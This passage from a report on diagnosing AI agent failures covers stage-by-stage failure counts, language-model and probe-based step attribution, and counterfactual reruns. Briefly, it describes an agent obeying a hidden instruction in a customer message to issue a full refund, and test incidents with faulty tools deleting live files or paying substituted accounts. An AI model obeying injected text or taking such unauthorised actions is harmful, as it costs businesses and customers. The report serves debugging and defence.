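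Reading backwards can miss errors that the agent corrected, such as the misspelt address. Barke and colleagues read each trace from the beginning and marked every failure before choosing the critical one. Their method is better for the first traces a team reads, when the team doesn't yet know what kinds of mistakes its agent makes. Jarmak also recommends including some apparent successes, such as runs that passed only after an unexplained retry.

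Both methods are slow. Barke and colleagues spent an average of 20 minutes on each customer-service trace, which typically had 36 steps. At that rate, the shop would need 50 hours to read its 150 failures. The experts working with Zhang and colleagues spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, partly because they had to visit websites to check whether information an agent had not found was there. A team with less time can read a random sample of failures, spread across tasks so that five failures with the same cause don't dominate it. Language models can suggest where to look, but they often pick the wrong step.

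### Counting first failures by stage

The invented shop's team reads all 150 failed trials. The shop's agent handles requests in five stages, and the team assigns each failed trial to the first stage with a wrong result that the agent never corrected. The agent still passes the first stage if it misspells an email address and then corrects it.

| Stage | Trials that reach it | First failures | Share that pass it |
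|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customer | 500 | 10 | 98.0% |
| Find order | 490 | 60 | 87.8% |
| Check policy | 430 | 36 | 91.6% |
| Act | 394 | 20 | 94.9% |
| Confirm | 374 | 24 | 93.6% |

Each share is conditional, because it includes only trials that got through the earlier stages. For example, 490 trials identified the right customer and 430 of those found the right order, which gives 430/490, or 87.8%. Multiplying the five shares gives

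490/500 × 430/490 × 394/430 × 374/394 × 350/374 = 350/500 = 70%

Every number except the first denominator and the last numerator cancels, so the product equals the pass rate even when the stages aren't independent.

The conditional shares help the team estimate how much a repair could raise the pass rate. If the agent always found the right order, the 60 trials that now fail at that stage would continue to the later stages, where some would fail. Assuming they did as well in those stages as the other trials, the pass rate would rise to 70%/0.878, or about 80%. Adding all 60 trials to the passes would overestimate the rate at 82%.

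Some trials can't fail at a particular stage, and counting them as passes raises that stage's pass rate. Suppose the shop's order-status requests need no policy check. Of the 430 trials that found the right order, 188 were order-status requests, which count as passing that stage automatically. The other 242 had to check the policy, and 36 of them failed. The pass rate among those 242 was 85.1%, compared with the 91.6% in the table.

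A second table separates these routes by comparing the last stage that went well with the first that failed.

| Last good stage | Identify customer | Find order | Check policy | Act | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | | | | |
| Identify customer | | 60 | | | |
| Find order | | | 36 | 6 | |
| Check policy | | | | 14 | |
| Act | | | | | 24 |

The columns show the first failing stage. If every trial went through all five stages in order, the numbers would form a single diagonal and add nothing to the first table. Here, the 20 failures at the "act" stage include 14 refund requests that had passed a policy check and 6 order-status requests that had skipped it. For order-status requests, acting means retrieving the delivery status. Each route may have a different number of trials, so counts alone can mislead. The "act" stage received 206 trials through a policy check and 188 directly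 from finding the order, so the failure rates were 6.8% and 3.2%.

A large count in one cell shows where the team should read more closely, but the trials in that cell may have failed for different reasons. In some of the 60 failures between identifying the customer and finding the order, the agent may have chosen the last order in a list, while in others it may have confused two similar products. Each task was run five times, so the 10 failures to identify the customer could come from only two tasks that failed every time.

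### Agents without fixed stages

A coding agent may search a repository, edit a file, run the tests and then search again. When a run returns to an earlier stage, the "last good stage" becomes ambiguous, and the conditional shares no longer multiply to give the pass rate. The team could instead use milestones the agent must reach whatever route it takes, such as finding the faulty function.

Jarmak suggests broader phases, such as planning, execution and self-diagnosis, in which the agent interprets the results of its own work. Each phase requires different evidence. A reader diagnoses a planning failure by checking whether the agent understood the goal and its constraints, and an execution failure by comparing the plan with the commands the agent ran. The phases can be hard to separate, since a poor search can lead to a poor plan. If two reviewers repeatedly assign the same cases to different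 phases, the definitions need revision or the traces lack information.

Another option is to record how far through the trace the failure occurred. Barke and colleagues did this for 1,022 traces from MAST, an existing collection of runs by multi-agent systems. AppWorld runs tended to fail early and Magentic-One runs later. This pattern is tentative because an automated tool chose the failing steps and the collection had no human labels to check them against.

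## How accurately language models locate the failing step

The shop's team needs about 50 hours to read its 150 failed trials, and must repeat the work for every new version of the agent. A language model can read a trace in seconds, but this is useful only if it often picks the same failing step as a careful human reader. Researchers have measured this agreement mainly on one dataset, Who&When.

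### The Who&When dataset

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. The tasks are questions from two similar benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from automatically assembled teams of agents and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have a median of 32 steps and a maximum of 130.

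The experts who labelled the traces were unsure of many of their first labels, so a model that disagrees with a label is not always wrong, and a perfect score is not a realistic target.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the error:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time, decides whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first mistake it finds.
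- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

They ran each method with and without the correct answer to the task. The table averages the two conditions.

| Method | Right agent | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
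| Binary search | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The paper's best-known results are 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% accuracy in identifying the failing step. The second figure is the step-by-step method's average over short and long traces, and the first comes from a different method. Reading the whole trace at once helped the model identify the agent, but on short traces it identified the step less accurately than random guessing. A combined method first used the whole trace to identify the agent, then checked only that agent's steps. It found the right step in 12.3% of long traces but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the trace once.

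Near misses were more common. On long traces, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labeled failing step, in either direction, 43% of the time. This is a loose test, because that range covers about a third of a typical long trace.

Giving the model the correct answer raised the step-by-step score on short traces from 15.3% to 25.5%. The shop's grader already reports which criterion a trial failed, so the team should give the model that criterion along with the trace.

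### Newer models on the same traces

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When in October 2026. The trace counts in brackets follow from the published percentages, which are all multiples of 1/63 for short traces and 1/28 for long ones.

| Model | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
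|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% (33 of 63) | 35.7% (10 of 28) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% (32 of 63) | 25.0% (7 of 28) |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% (32 of 63) | 35.7% (10 of 28) |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% (29 of 63) | 39.3% (11 of 28) |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% (27 of 63) | 28.6% (8 of 28) |

These scores are far above those of GPT-4o, but the differences between the models are too small to rank them reliably. The best model on each set leads by only one trace. Even the six-trace gap between GPT-5.6 Terra and Sonnet 5 on short traces would be statistically significant only if Sonnet 5 had found no step that Terra missed. The 95% Wilson interval for the best score is 40% to 64% on short traces and 24% to 58% on long ones.

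Some of the improvement over 2025 may have other causes. Zheng and colleagues ran these models through a software kit for Cursor, a coding agent, so Cursor's harness may have contributed. The labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. But stronger models have appeared since the test, so the best achievable score is probably higher now.

The models were better at identifying the responsible agent than the failing step. On the long traces, Opus 5 identified the agent 82% of the time and the step 36% of the time. Identifying the agent would help a team decide which of several agents to work on, but the shop has only one agent and needs to know the step.

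### What a model's activations reveal

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, contain information about the failing step that is missing from its answer. They ran traces through seven open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate the failing step from the others. On a new trace, the probe scores every step and predicts the one with the highest score.

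On short traces, the probes found the failing step 36.5 to 47.6% of the time, depending on the model. The best of three prompting methods found it 11.1 to 23.8% of the time with the same models. On long traces, the probes found it 17.9 to 28.6% of the time, compared with 3.6 to 17.9% for prompting.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer without expressing it. But the comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled traces and the prompted models did not. A probe could learn regularities in the labels that have little to do with understanding the failure. In the short traces, for example, the labelled step comes fourth on average, and activations usually carry some information about position. The researchers also trained probes at two points in every layer but do not explain how they chose which one to report. Choosing the probe that scored best on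 the 28 test traces would inflate the reported score.

The researchers then tried to make the models use this information through their attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. They used labelled traces to find heads that tended to focus on the failing step, and separately identified heads that strongly influenced the answer. While the model read a new trace, they took a vote among the first group and fed the winning step into the second. All seven models scored higher this way than with any of the prompting methods, reaching 22.2 to 38.1% on short traces and 10.7 to 28.6% on long ones.

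Both techniques require access to a model's internals, which commercial services rarely provide. The shop could still run a small open-weight model on its own computers to read traces from another model. But the best direct answers from the large commercial models were more accurate than any of these probes, so the shop would gain little accuracy.

### Checking each step against explicit rules

Barke and colleagues' method, AgentRx, gives the model more evidence before asking it to locate the failing step. AgentRx first converts the log into a common format with numbered steps. A language model then writes constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. It bases some on the company's policy, if there is one, and on the tool schemas, which formally describe what each tool accepts and returns. It bases others on the task and the steps so far. In one trace, an agent reported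 11 available T-shirt options, and AgentRx generated a constraint that checked this number by counting the options in the tool's result.

Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. Code checks the assertions that depend on structured data, and a language model checks the rest. AgentRx records every violation with its step number and evidence. In the invented seven-step trace, where the agent misspells an email address, recovers, and later refunds the toaster, the constraints might be:

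| Assertion | Guard | Steps that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| The email address matches the customer's message | The agent calls the lookup tool | 2 |
| The chosen order contains the damaged item | The agent selects or refunds an order | 4 and 6 |
| The agent has already checked the return period | The agent calls the refund tool | None |

Finally, another call to a language model, the judge, reads the task, the trace and the violations, sometimes with a checklist of questions about types of failure. It selects the first step whose violations are enough to explain why the run failed. In the example, it should dismiss step 2, because the agent corrected the address, and choose step 4. The model that wrote the constraints can make mistakes too, so the judge can ignore a violation that the rest of the trace contradicts.

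Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on 170 labelled traces and averaged the results over three runs. The baseline was the same judge without the added violations or checklist.

| Type of trace | Traces | Median steps | Judge alone | Best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (*τ-bench*) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
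| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed traces from two earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The gains are about five more correct traces in customer service, one in cloud incidents, two in web and file tasks, and four in the mixed set. They are probably somewhat too high, because the last column shows the best of several versions, picked by their scores on these same traces. The best version for cloud incidents used only the checklist. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the customer-service score rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, and no version beat the judge alone on the Magentic-One traces.

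Wrong verdicts were also closer to the labeled step. The average distance on the Magentic-One traces fell from 22.5 steps to 12.4 with one version of AgentRx, which matters to a person who starts reading the trace at the step named in the verdict. A cheaper version, which writes all the constraints in one pass, cost $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. For the shop's 150 failures, that would be $27 instead of $7.50, a small difference compared with the cost of 50 hours of work.

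Even a real violation can mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned as if the system had downloaded a PDF, but it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to step 51, where a safety policy blocked an action. That block was a late consequence of the mistaken plan.

### Following an error from step to step

A list of violations does not show which one led to the others. In the toaster trace, the wrong order number appears in the agent's note and again in the refund call, and a reader has to connect the two to find the step where the agent first made the mistake.

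*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a system for diagnosing failures and repairing harnesses. HarnessFix adds data-flow links to the trace, each connecting a piece of information to the later step that used it or should have used it. In one example, an agent read documentation stating that a payment request must include the recipient's email address, then sent a request without one. The link shows the requirement and the faulty request together.

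A control-flow link records why the harness moved from one step to the next. In the same run, the agent's code finished without crashing, so the harness recorded a success and let the agent end the task, even though no payment request existed.

Chen and colleagues measured the value of these links on 80 failed traces, 20 from each of four benchmarks. Three annotators had labelled the steps responsible for the failures.

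| Information given to the model | Right step |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | 55.0% (44 of 80) |
| Trace with data-flow links | 70.0% (56 of 80) |
| Trace with data-flow and control-flow links | 77.5% (62 of 80) |
| Full representation | 85.0% (68 of 80) |

The full representation also connects the steps to the prompts, tool descriptions and code behind them, but the links alone account for 22.5 of the 30 points gained. The improvement from 55% to 85% is better evidence for the method than Chen and colleagues' comparison of their 85% with the 45 to 52% that earlier techniques typically achieve. All four conditions used the same traces, whereas the earlier techniques were tested on different ones. Chen and colleagues' traces may have been easier to diagnose, since the model scored 55% on them without help.

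In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on all 184 Who&When traces. Their method, DeFA, has a language model map which steps use information from earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and looks for the correction that would have turned the failure into a success. In one run, a browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent overlooked a film in the table at step 16, and at step 19 the system answered five films instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the error to step 16.

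DeFA found the failing step in 48.9 to 52.7% of traces, depending on which of three models it used. The same models scored 14.7 to 17.9% when they read the trace all at once and 35.9 to 39.7% with AgentRx. When Deng and colleagues kept the same list of candidates but removed the information about how errors spread, the best score fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. DeFA was less accurate on long traces, finding the failing step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

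A stronger model may provide much of the same benefit as DeFA. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Terra with direct prompting found the failing step in 43 of 91 traces (47%). The mix of short and long traces was almost the same as in DeFA's test, and the 95% interval of 37% to 57% includes DeFA's best score. Testing DeFA and direct prompting with the same frontier model would show whether DeFA adds to the gain from a stronger model.

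DeFA reached 80.3% on Who&When Pro, a later dataset made by inserting errors into runs. But the same model scored 69.7% on that dataset by reading each trace all at once, compared with 17.9% on the original dataset. Inserted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. If the shop tested a diagnostic tool by inserting errors into successful traces, it would probably overestimate how well the tool handles real failures.

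### Learning from traces without step labels

Labeling individual steps takes a lot of work, but a grader can identify failed runs automatically. SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, therefore learns from failed traces without step labels. An open-weight model reads the traces, and SOAP finds the main patterns in the model's activations. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so a step that matches these patterns poorly may be the one that failed.

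This score tends to flag a step later than the one that failed. In one Who&When trace, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover looked stranger than the click that caused them. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. SOAP corrects for it by using the model's attention to estimate how much each later step relied on each earlier one, then shifting part of the later steps' scores back to the earlier steps. The correction raised accuracy on short traces from 39.2% to 47.6%, but on long traces only from 33.3% to 34.5%.

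The researchers compared SOAP with two other trained methods, OAT and StepFinder, using the same 9-billion-parameter model to represent the steps for all three. OAT learns what successful runs look like and flags departures from them. StepFinder learns from runs with step labels and deliberately introduced errors.

| Method | Training data | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
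| SOAP | Failed runs, no step labels | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| OAT | Successful runs | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| StepFinder | Failed runs with step labels | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Reading all at once | None | 17.5% | 11.5% |

SOAP had an advantage in this comparison because its reference traces came from the same collection as the test traces, while OAT and StepFinder had learned from other collections. It also needed some step labels, because the researchers used a separate fifth of the traces to choose its settings. One important setting limited suspicion to the earlier steps with the strongest connection. When SOAP spread suspicion over all earlier steps instead, its score on short traces was only 40.2%.

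Labelling the failing step may still be worth the effort. In *RECAST*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the activations for the step that caused a failure look much like those for the steps around it. They trained a model to tell them apart, using 1,496 failed runs with labelled steps and 1,044 successful runs. It beat the strongest competing method in their test by 5.7 percentage points on the short Who&When traces and 9.2 on the long ones.

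With only 6 to 12 unlabelled traces as a reference, SOAP came within about four points of its full score on Who&When. The shop has already labelled its 150 failed traces by hand, so it could tune such a method and test it on separate tasks. SOAP takes less than a second per trace on a high-end graphics processor, so it would be practical to scan every failure of each new version.

### Ranking suspects and counting stages

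The best AgentRx version found the right step in 42.7% of customer service traces, which are the closest match to the shop's agent. At that rate, it would be right about 64 of the shop's 150 failures and wrong about the other 86, and the team couldn't tell from a single verdict whether it was correct. One verdict on one trace is therefore not enough reason to change the harness.

The set of candidate steps that DeFA considers before its final choice is more reliable than the choice itself, and included the labelled step in 83.2% of traces. A person could read those steps first and go through the rest of the trace only if none of them explained the failure. Deng and colleagues do not report how many steps the set usually contains, so it is unclear how much time this would save.

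Verdicts can also be informative in aggregate. Zhang and colleagues' three methods rarely found the right step in a long trace, but all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. Diagnoses can improve an agent's later performance even when many are wrong. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's output to revise written instructions for spreadsheet agents, and accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the original method of analysing failures.

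The direction of a model's errors determines whether the shop can trust a count. Suppose a model assigns the 150 failures to the five stages of the agent's work and is right half the time. The first column below gives the true counts from the team's reading. In the second, the model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four stages. In the third, each wrong answer is one stage too late, except that failures in the last stage stay there. All the figures are invented.

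| Stage | True count | Errors spread evenly | Errors one stage late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify customer | 10 | 22.5 | 5 |
| Find order | 60 | 41.25 | 35 |
| Check policy | 36 | 32.25 | 48 |
| Act | 20 | 26.25 | 28 |
| Confirm | 24 | 27.75 | 34 |

Evenly spread errors bring the stages' counts closer together but keep them in the right order on average. If *n* is a stage's true count, its expected count is 0.5 × *n* + 0.125 × (150 − *n*). "Find order" still has the highest expected count, but if the verdicts are independent, "check policy" would equal or overtake it in about 14% of sets of 150 verdicts. With 600 failures in the same proportions, this would fall to about 1%.

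Placing failures too late in the trace puts "check policy" first, so the team would start by repairing the wrong stage. More traces would not help, because the same share of failures would be misplaced each time. This is a realistic risk, since both AgentRx and SOAP's uncorrected score sometimes pointed to late symptoms. A method that stops at the first mistake could instead place the failure too early by blaming a harmless slip, such as the misspelt email address.

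The team can check for this by comparing the model's verdicts with its own labels, stage by stage. If the model places half of the failures in each of the first four stages one stage too late, the team can recover the true counts by working through the stages in order. Having 5 verdicts for "identify customer" means there were 10 real failures, of which the model placed 5 in "find order". Subtracting those 5 from the 35 verdicts for "find order" leaves 30, which means there were 60 real failures at that stage. The team then repeats the calculation for the later stages. As with the model grader, the correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and it magnifies any mistake in them. If the true share moved from "find order" were 40% instead of 50%, the 30 remaining verdicts would mean 50 real failures instead of 60. The team therefore needs enough hand-labelled traces from each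 stage, and a fresh sample when it changes the agent or the model that reads the traces.

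## Rerunning a failed run with one step changed

A label on a trace, whether a person or a model chose it, is a hypothesis about cause. The trace of the toaster refund shows that the agent noted the wrong order number at step 4 and refunded the wrong order at step 6, but it can't show what the agent would have done with the right number. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of finished transcripts cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They cite an earlier study in which poor checking was a common label for failed runs but also appeared often in successful ones. To test the hypothesis, the team has to rerun the agent from the suspected step with one thing changed.

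### Testing a step in the toaster refund

The team restores everything to its state just before step 4, including the customer's records and the text in the model's context. It then replaces the agent's note with one that gives the kettle's order number. The same agent continues on its own to the end, and the grader checks the refund records as usual. The team does this ten times because the agent doesn't behave identically every time. In this invented example, 8 of the 10 reruns pass.

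Some of those reruns might have passed without the correction. The team therefore restores the same state ten more times, puts the agent's original note back and lets it continue. Three of these reruns pass, because the agent sometimes notices at step 5 that the order it is checking is for a toaster. Eight of the ten corrected reruns passed, so the estimated effect of the correction is 80% − 30%, or 50 percentage points.

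Ten reruns of each kind are still few. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 7% of the time if the correction made no difference. With 16 passes out of 20 against 6 out of 20, that would fall to about 0.4%.

The team can repeat the experiment at other steps of the same run.

| Step | Correction | Passes with correction | Passes without | Difference |
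|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Spell the email address correctly | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 points |
| 4 | Note the kettle's order number | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50 points |
| 6 | Refund the kettle | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 90 points |
| 7 | Tell the customer about the wrong refund | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 points |

Restarting at step 2 lets the agent choose between the two orders again, so it passes about as often as it does on the kettle task in general, whether or not it misspells the address. This is why the unchanged reruns must start from the same step as the corrected ones. The difference is largest at step 6 because the shop can't reverse a refund, so the original action always leads to failure. But step 4 is still the decisive step because it is the earliest one whose correction helps.

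### How often failed runs recover without a correction

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often an ordinary retry fixes a failed run. They restarted 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks, each from the beginning and up to three times, with no information about what had gone wrong. At least one restart passed in 6.9% of cases. The rate was lower when they asked the system to reflect on its failed answer (4.3%) or gave it comments from a second agent (3.7%). They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

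A rerun can pass even though the original fault remains. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. It never obtained the weather records, but in one restart it guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

Recovery was more common in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which uses a simulated back office of an online shop to test how well language models diagnose failures. A model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. Its score is the pass rate of five reruns with that action minus the pass rate of five reruns with the agent's original action at the same step. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, although the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Reruns from a random step with the original action passed 27.7%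 of the time. Reruns from just before the first irreversible action passed only 3.5% of the time on average, because Canale and Soulis kept only failures that rarely recovered from that point. The chance of recovery evidently depends heavily on where the run restarts.

In one of these runs, the agent's email to a customer failed the final check. Seven models proposed a corrected email, and all five reruns passed, compared with one of five using the original. Another model changed the amount of an earlier refund. None of its five reruns passed, while three of five passed with the original refund. Only the comparison with the unchanged reruns showed that this change lowered the pass rate rather than having no effect.

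Luan and colleagues also tried a targeted correction. Rules and a language model flagged a suspicious step, and the system resumed from there with an instruction matched to the type of error. This repaired 20.1% of the failures in one try, compared with 3.7% when the system resumed from a random step without such an instruction. Because the targeted reruns changed both the starting step and the instruction, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Resuming from the flagged step without the instruction would separate the two effects.

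### Several attempts in one run

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DoVer* that looking for a single failing step is often a mistake. Many agents make a plan, try it, and make a new plan when it doesn't work, and each attempt can fail for its own reason. In one run from the Who&When dataset of labelled failures, a browsing agent scrolled through a web page to find old material, tried a calendar, went back to scrolling, and finally tried to guess the web address.

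Reviewers re-examined the Who&When labels for 29 runs on GAIA questions and considered 14 uncertain. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts with different possible errors. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was responsible. For instance, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the labels that the reviewers considered certain but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so part of the low accuracy on this dataset is due to uncertain labels.

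The DoVer method has a language model split a failed run into attempts and hypothesize an error in each. It then edits the coordinating agent's plan or its instruction to another agent, restores the state saved before that point, and reruns the system from there three times. A hypothesis is confirmed if at least two reruns pass. If the agents carry out the change in at least two reruns but the run still fails, the hypothesis is partly confirmed when the agents get noticeably further than before and refuted when they don't. All other results are inconclusive.

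| Source of the failed runs | Hypotheses | Reruns that passed | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

On a fourth set, of school mathematics problems solved by a different agent system, 49% of reruns passed.

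More than half of the 234 hypotheses in the table were inconclusive, usually because the agents could not or did not follow the new instruction. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. Such cases can still be useful. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for jumping to the end of a page and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

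The confirmed and refuted counts may both include errors. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that prompt for a revised final answer, neither of which repaired any of the 26 GAIA failures, but they did not rerun the same steps unchanged. An agent that passes 30% of unchanged reruns will pass at least two out of three about 22% of the time, and DoVer would count that as a confirmation. A refutation can also be wrong if the run contains a second mistake, as in the shop's run with too small a refund and an unwanted cancellation.

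### Redrawing a decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) compares distributions of outcomes. The tool can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees or switch to another model from a chosen step onward. It can also have the same agent make the same decision again. If the outcome often changes when it does, the outcome was not yet settled at that step.

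Resampling an early decision also resamples every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the last step where resampling improves the outcome by more than chance would explain. In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to comply, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Under Shah's rule, the decision to comply is to blame, because the later steps only carry it out.

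The rule won't always identify the decisive step. In the toaster run, the agent could still notice its mistake at step 5, so Shah's rule would probably identify a step after the wrong note. The result may also depend on the number of reruns, since more reruns can reveal a small chance of recovery at a later step.

When two steps cause a failure only in combination, correcting either one prevents it, so each seems fully responsible. For this case, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each step's share is the amount it adds to the chance of failure when it joins the steps before it, averaged over every possible order of the steps. In a simulated three-step run that failed only if the first two steps both went wrong, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about 0 to the third, and the total of 0.909 was close to the correct value of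 0.91. The same calculation could divide the blame between the shop's short refund and its unwanted cancellation.

Shah tested the attribution methods only on small simulated models with known causes, and excludes real tools that change outside systems.

### Adding short reruns to a diagnosis from the log

Rerunning only part of a run takes less computation, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it improves a model's choice of the failing step. The benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, each with a human label, a full trace and an environment in which the run can restart. A language model with tools for searching the trace found the labelled step in 30.3% of cases. In a second version, the model proposed up to three candidate steps and described the behaviour it would expect without the mistake. The researchers replayed the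 run to each candidate, altered the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps. Accuracy rose to 33.3%, or six or seven more runs out of 220.

The reruns stopped after three steps because many runs would have failed later for other reasons, and because longer reruns add more random variation. The check shows whether the agent's behaviour improves over those steps, but not whether the correction would have made the task succeed.

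Recording more of the original run helped far more than the reruns did. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs to each step and the description of the system, accuracy without reruns fell from 30% to 17%. A team that doesn't yet save the exact input to each model call should probably do that first.

### Turning an incident into a repeatable test

A team can use a recording of a run to test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's run at every point where a rerun could differ: each model call, tool call and choice of what to do next. In its cut-point replay, the developer chooses which of these points to run live with new code, and the recording supplies the original responses at the rest.

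Suppose the shop adds a check to its refund tool that compares the item in the order with the item in the complaint. To test it, the team takes the model's original request to refund the toaster from the recording and runs the new tool on it in a test environment. The test passes if the tool refuses. The team doesn't have to wait for the model to repeat the mistake, and it can run the test after every code change.

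Chawla and Koul built six small incidents to try this out.

| Incident | What the faulty tool did | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Used the order number as the amount | Limit on the amount |
| Invoice | Sent the wrong currency | Currency check |
| Share trade | Read an amount of money as a number of shares | Limit on the trade's value |
| Email | Wrote to too many people | List of permitted recipients |
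| Payout | Paid a substituted account | Account check |
| File deletion | Deleted a file in the live system | Permission check before deletion |

In the trading incident, the faulty tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for about $1,000. For all six incidents, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and a harmless edit.

Programmers often test software by stubbing, which means replacing a live call with a stored response. Chawla and Koul compared their method with a test that stubbed every call. That test failed the repaired code in all six incidents because it returned the recorded unsafe result without running the new tool. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would catch. The cut-point tests caught 51 and full stubbing caught none. The cut-point tests missed 141 changes, but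 none of these let the recorded unsafe action through. Of the 141, 110 didn't change the tool's decision on the recorded input, and the other 31 affected details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label.

These incidents demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how well it would find faults in practice. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, gave each agent only three steps, and used simulated responses instead of a real model. Each recording also covers only one input, so a refund check that works for the kettle and toaster could still fail for a lamp. If the shop changes the agent's prompt instead of a tool, the model's recorded reply to the old prompt no longer applies, so the team has to run the model live and go back to comparing repeated reruns.

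### When the restored run differs from the original

All these methods assume that the team can restore the earlier state, but a saved state may omit something important. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a model, using 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. When they restored a state five times, the five copies always behaved identically, which suggested that the restoration had worked. But the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. After they saved and restored that too, all 24 matched the original.

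The final grades were all the same, so comparing only passes and failures would have hidden the problem. It is unknown whether such differences would change a real agent's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that none of the earlier methods they reviewed, including DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reports measuring how closely its restored runs match the originals.

How faithful a replay seems also depends on what the team compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an old collection from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They accepted a replay if its printed output, database changes and grade all matched the original twice in a row. With the declared settings, 42 runs qualified. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 did. When they compared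 only the database changes and grade, 66 and 70 runs qualified, respectively. Most of the difference therefore came from text, chiefly the expiry times of login tokens, although four runs had real differences in the data.

Ignoring the text may be unsafe, because a live agent may react to it. Even replays that passed every check could differ later. In one pair, the printed output, database and grade all matched, but the two replays held different login tokens. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program on both replays, logging out and trying to add to a music playlist with an earlier token. One replay accepted the request and the other rejected it. They did not measure how often such differences would change the result of a repair, and they studied only one old version of AppWorld in detail.

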